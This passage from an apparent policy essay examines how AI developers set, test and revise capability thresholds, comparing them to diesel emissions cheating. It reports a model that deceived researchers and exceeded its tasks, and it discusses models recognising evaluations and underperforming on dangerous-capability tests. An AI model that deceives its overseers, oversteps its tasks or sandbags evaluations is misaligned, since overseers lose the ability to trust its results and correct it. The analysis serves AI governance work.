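The incentives are different for biological weapons. Hardly any legitimate customer wants help making one, so a developer loses few sales if its model can't provide it. That may lead the developer to remove the knowledge from the model, which would reduce the harm, as building a lighter drone does. The developer may also test for the ability less thoroughly, which would leave the harm unchanged. The Astra case is therefore weak evidence about how developers behave when a dangerous ability has little commercial value.

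### Who controls the result

Carmakers run many of their own tests, but a regulator sets the procedure and can repeat the tests. AI developers choose the tests, run most of them and interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues found that when outsiders need confidential information, developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. O'Brien writes that independent testers, including Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access to test the leading models rigorously.

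Under Anthropic's policy, whether a risk report must get a full external review depends partly on the company's own judgment. The review is required if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short of the threshold, the policy doesn't automatically require the review that might have corrected the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

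Developers accept some checks. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees its complete risk reports, lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. These arrangements would make a false result harder to hide than at Volkswagen, where supervisors told staff to conceal the software, but the developer still makes the final decision.

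### How little it takes to change a result

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, namely chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N means keeping the best of several attempts at a task.

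The second technique can change a result completely. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a company treats 50% as a warning sign, the model is far below that level with one attempt and well above it with ten. A determined attacker would presumably try more than once.

In the car model, a fix that worked only in the test cost $50 a car. Weak elicitation saves money, because ten attempts use ten times the computing power of one. It also leaves no evidence like the closely matched settings that exposed Mercedes's device. A limited set of AI tests looks much the same whether the developer wanted a low score or ran out of time.

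Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it wanted low scores. The company published these failings itself and judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had given staff time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, but they also let a model develop for longer before it is tested again.

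The best evidence against deliberate understatement is that developers have added safeguards before they knew that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra on 7 August and did not declare it Critical until 1 September. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

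Developers that act whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold also have less incentive to test badly, since poor tests should leave more doubt. This works only if they admit the doubt. These cases are encouraging, but the companies chose to publicise them, and a developer that quietly gave itself the benefit of the doubt would not have announced it.

### Whether anyone would notice

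Brundage and colleagues rank audits of AI developers by four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and current practice reaches the lowest at best.

Roadside instruments can detect a car that pollutes too much, but the harms that capability thresholds address are rare disasters. A model that could help build a weapon might go years without anyone using it that way, so a long period without incident is weak evidence that the developer rated the model correctly.

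Outsiders can observe a model's cyber ability more easily than its biological ability. Security researchers use these models every day, and they would probably notice if one rated below Critical kept finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Few people can safely check whether a model helps with biological weapons, and anyone who found out by using it to work on one would have no reason to report it. Developers therefore seem least likely to understate cyber ability, since they have little motive to do so and a fair chance of being caught. Understatement is a more serious worry in biology, where developers earn nothing from the ability.

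### When a company rewrites its own line

Carmakers can lobby for an easier standard but can't change it themselves, whereas AI developers can change their own frameworks and have done so repeatedly. The reasons in the table are the ones the developers gave.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
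| March 2025 | Anthropic splits its AI-research threshold in two and adds one for weapons programmes run by states | To clarify when models need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reduces its levels to High and Critical and moves persuasion out of the framework | To tie each level to specific commitments; persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring its "ASL-3" security standard to cover sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
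| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

Some of these changes tightened or clarified the rules, but the ones that loosened them are harder to judge. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected that argument, noting that the old Critical level covered a model able "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. Anthropic's May 2025 change was to a security standard it first applied eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard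 to what it could meet, but it may instead have noticed the problem only when it had to put the standard into practice.

The February 2026 change was the largest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

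The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little to reduce a risk that several companies create. But any company could make the same argument against almost any costly safety rule. A carmaker could have said in 1998 that if it alone cleaned up its engines, it would lose the market to dirtier rivals. Regulators solve this by applying the same limit to everyone, and Anthropic likewise says it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Until then, it promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

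Anthropic also raised its threshold for automated research. From March 2025, the lower of its two thresholds was the ability to automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this threshold out with confidence. Two weeks later it published the new policy. In the July 2026 version, the comparable threshold is the ability to replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or a doubling of the pace of progress. The company adopted this much higher threshold just as a model was approaching the old one. The duty attached to the old threshold partly survives, since Anthropic must now analyse the risk of sabotage in reports every three to six months, whether or not its models can automate research.

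The new policy may also make Anthropic more candid. In the car model, halving the penalty for missing the limit ended cheating. A company that no longer has to pause has less reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks. The drawback is that crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences. Companies are unlikely to game a threshold that triggers only a report, but a report won't stop a dangerous model.

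OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A model was then approaching the top threshold, so the timing would be suspicious if the new rules turned out weaker, but the signs so far suggest they won't. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document a structured case for safety before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement-learning run, though it described the most rigorous form of this as an aspiration.

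Laws now limit how much a company gains by rewriting its framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May that sets out how it meets Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents. Loosening a voluntary policy therefore does not change a company's legal obligations, but those obligations do not cover every commitment. Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, and the company could withdraw it by publishing a new version of its framework.

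If AI developers shared thresholds, they could no longer use the excuse that their competitors have none. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One of the proposed tests is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to attack "many hardened systems", but it is less directly related to the harm. Training that makes a model more useful can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer might avoid crossing a perplexity threshold even with a more dangerous model.

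### A model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October and that its own researchers had raised the safety concerns. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

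OpenAI controlled the tests and had a finished product that it expected to be a major improvement, but it still accepted an unfavourable result. This counts against the idea that developers always arrange to pass their own tests. Volkswagen's managers, by contrast, cheated on emissions tests when their engines couldn't meet the limit at an acceptable cost.

The decision had little to do with capability thresholds, though. OpenAI had already released a model at its highest level for cybersecurity, but shelved this one because of how it behaved. A model that deceives its users is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve it. Doing so probably cost the company less than it appears, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. Another incident would also have been especially embarrassing after the Hugging Face break-in.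 A harder test of these incentives would be a model that customers would love and that fails only on a danger they never see.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Its output mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on such mentions would therefore miss most cases.

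A language model that recognises a test resembles Volkswagen's software, but nobody at Anthropic has to have intended this. The model learns from enormous amounts of text and may come to notice that a test scenario is artificial without anyone training it to. It can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Models can, however, underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer may then believe the false result, just as everyone else does.

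Larger fines deter a company that games its tests, but do nothing about a model that misleads a company acting in good faith. For the second problem, O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent testers access to the models' internal workings, and monitoring models more closely after release. The two problems overlap if a developer learns that its model recognises tests and does nothing because the results are convenient. Courts in the diesel cases disagreed about whether a ban should depend on what the designers intended. A rule for AI that required proof of intent would probably miss most evaluation awareness.

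### Training for the known questions

Developers can also do well on a test by concentrating on what it covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that when the set leaves out some of what matters, no way of scoring it can guarantee the best model for society.

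Their remedy is to choose tasks at random and in secret. A developer that doesn't know which tasks will be chosen does best by preparing for every task it thinks might be. If it expects the test to reflect what society needs, it will build the right model. The further its expectations are from those needs, the larger the possible loss.

The secrecy wears off, because each round of testing reveals some tasks. In the model, the upper limit on society's loss rises in proportion to

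m / (m + F)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number that exist. Using fewer tasks each time slows the leak but makes scores less reliable. The table assumes 1,000 tasks and scores that vary by about 30 points from task to task.

| Tasks per round | Typical random error in the score | m / (m + F) after 4 rounds | m / (m + F) after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 0.04 | 0.34 |
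| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.17 | 0.72 |

A weekly leaderboard with 50 tasks would reveal far more information in a year than a quarterly test with 10. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can recover by continually adding new kinds of task, but not by drawing new questions from the same distribution. They tested this in a simulation based partly on a real benchmark and did not study developers' actual behaviour.

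The theory assumes that developers want their models to score high, which is true of tests for honesty or reliability. On tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer worried about crossing a threshold would want its model to score low. Keeping the questions secret may help there too, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail only those questions. Without knowing them, it would have to make the model weaker across the whole subject. Secrecy offers no such protection if the developer runs the tests itself.

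### Countermeasures and what they cost

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its elicitation duties, signatories are expected to test a model with methods at least as good as those a realistic attacker would use. This directly addresses the single-attempt problem, and the main costs are computing power and skilled staff. Weak elicitation saves developers money, but under the Code it could also be a breach. To identify a breach, a regulator would have to know what good elicitation looks like for each new model. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether testing has improved.

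A safety margin requires a developer to act before a model reaches the threshold, so some harmless models get expensive safeguards. OpenAI in effect applied a margin to Astra when it acted on a result it couldn't rule out. Anthropic's first policy had a numerical margin, under which tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this and that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It relied on rough forecasts instead and revised the policy. A margin also lowers the point at which safeguards are required, but the requirements still increase abruptly there, so a developer that wanted to avoid them would aim below the new point.

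Undisclosed tests take more work to maintain, because evaluators must keep writing new ones, and they give less consistent scores. Benchmarks of ordinary abilities already use part of this approach. Truong and colleagues cite LiveBench, which updates its tasks every month. For dangerous capabilities, outsiders would need to hold the tests and have enough access to the model to run them properly before its release.

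Outside auditors could provide that access. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government testing before release as well as independent assessments. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and to mark their conclusions as out of date when the model changes. This would require developers to share closely guarded information, and there are still too few qualified auditors. Auditors' independence matters as much as their access. Enron's auditor had access to the accounts, but Enron also paid it to help design the structures it checked.

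Developers and outsiders have so far tried only weaker versions. Anthropic has committed to having outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its own procedures. The review won't assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right, so a company could follow every procedure and still set its threshold too high.

Checks after release are the closest equivalent to the road tests that brought down diesel emissions. Developers can monitor how people use a model, and outside researchers can test the version customers get, using techniques that did not exist at launch. Monitoring uses computing power, produces false alarms and raises privacy concerns. Developers already do some of it, but O'Brien reports that proven methods are scarce, even though a US government review found broad agreement that they are needed. Just as a carmaker can recall a car that fails on the road,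 a developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own servers. But it cannot retrieve copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, even if later tests show that the model had crossed a threshold.
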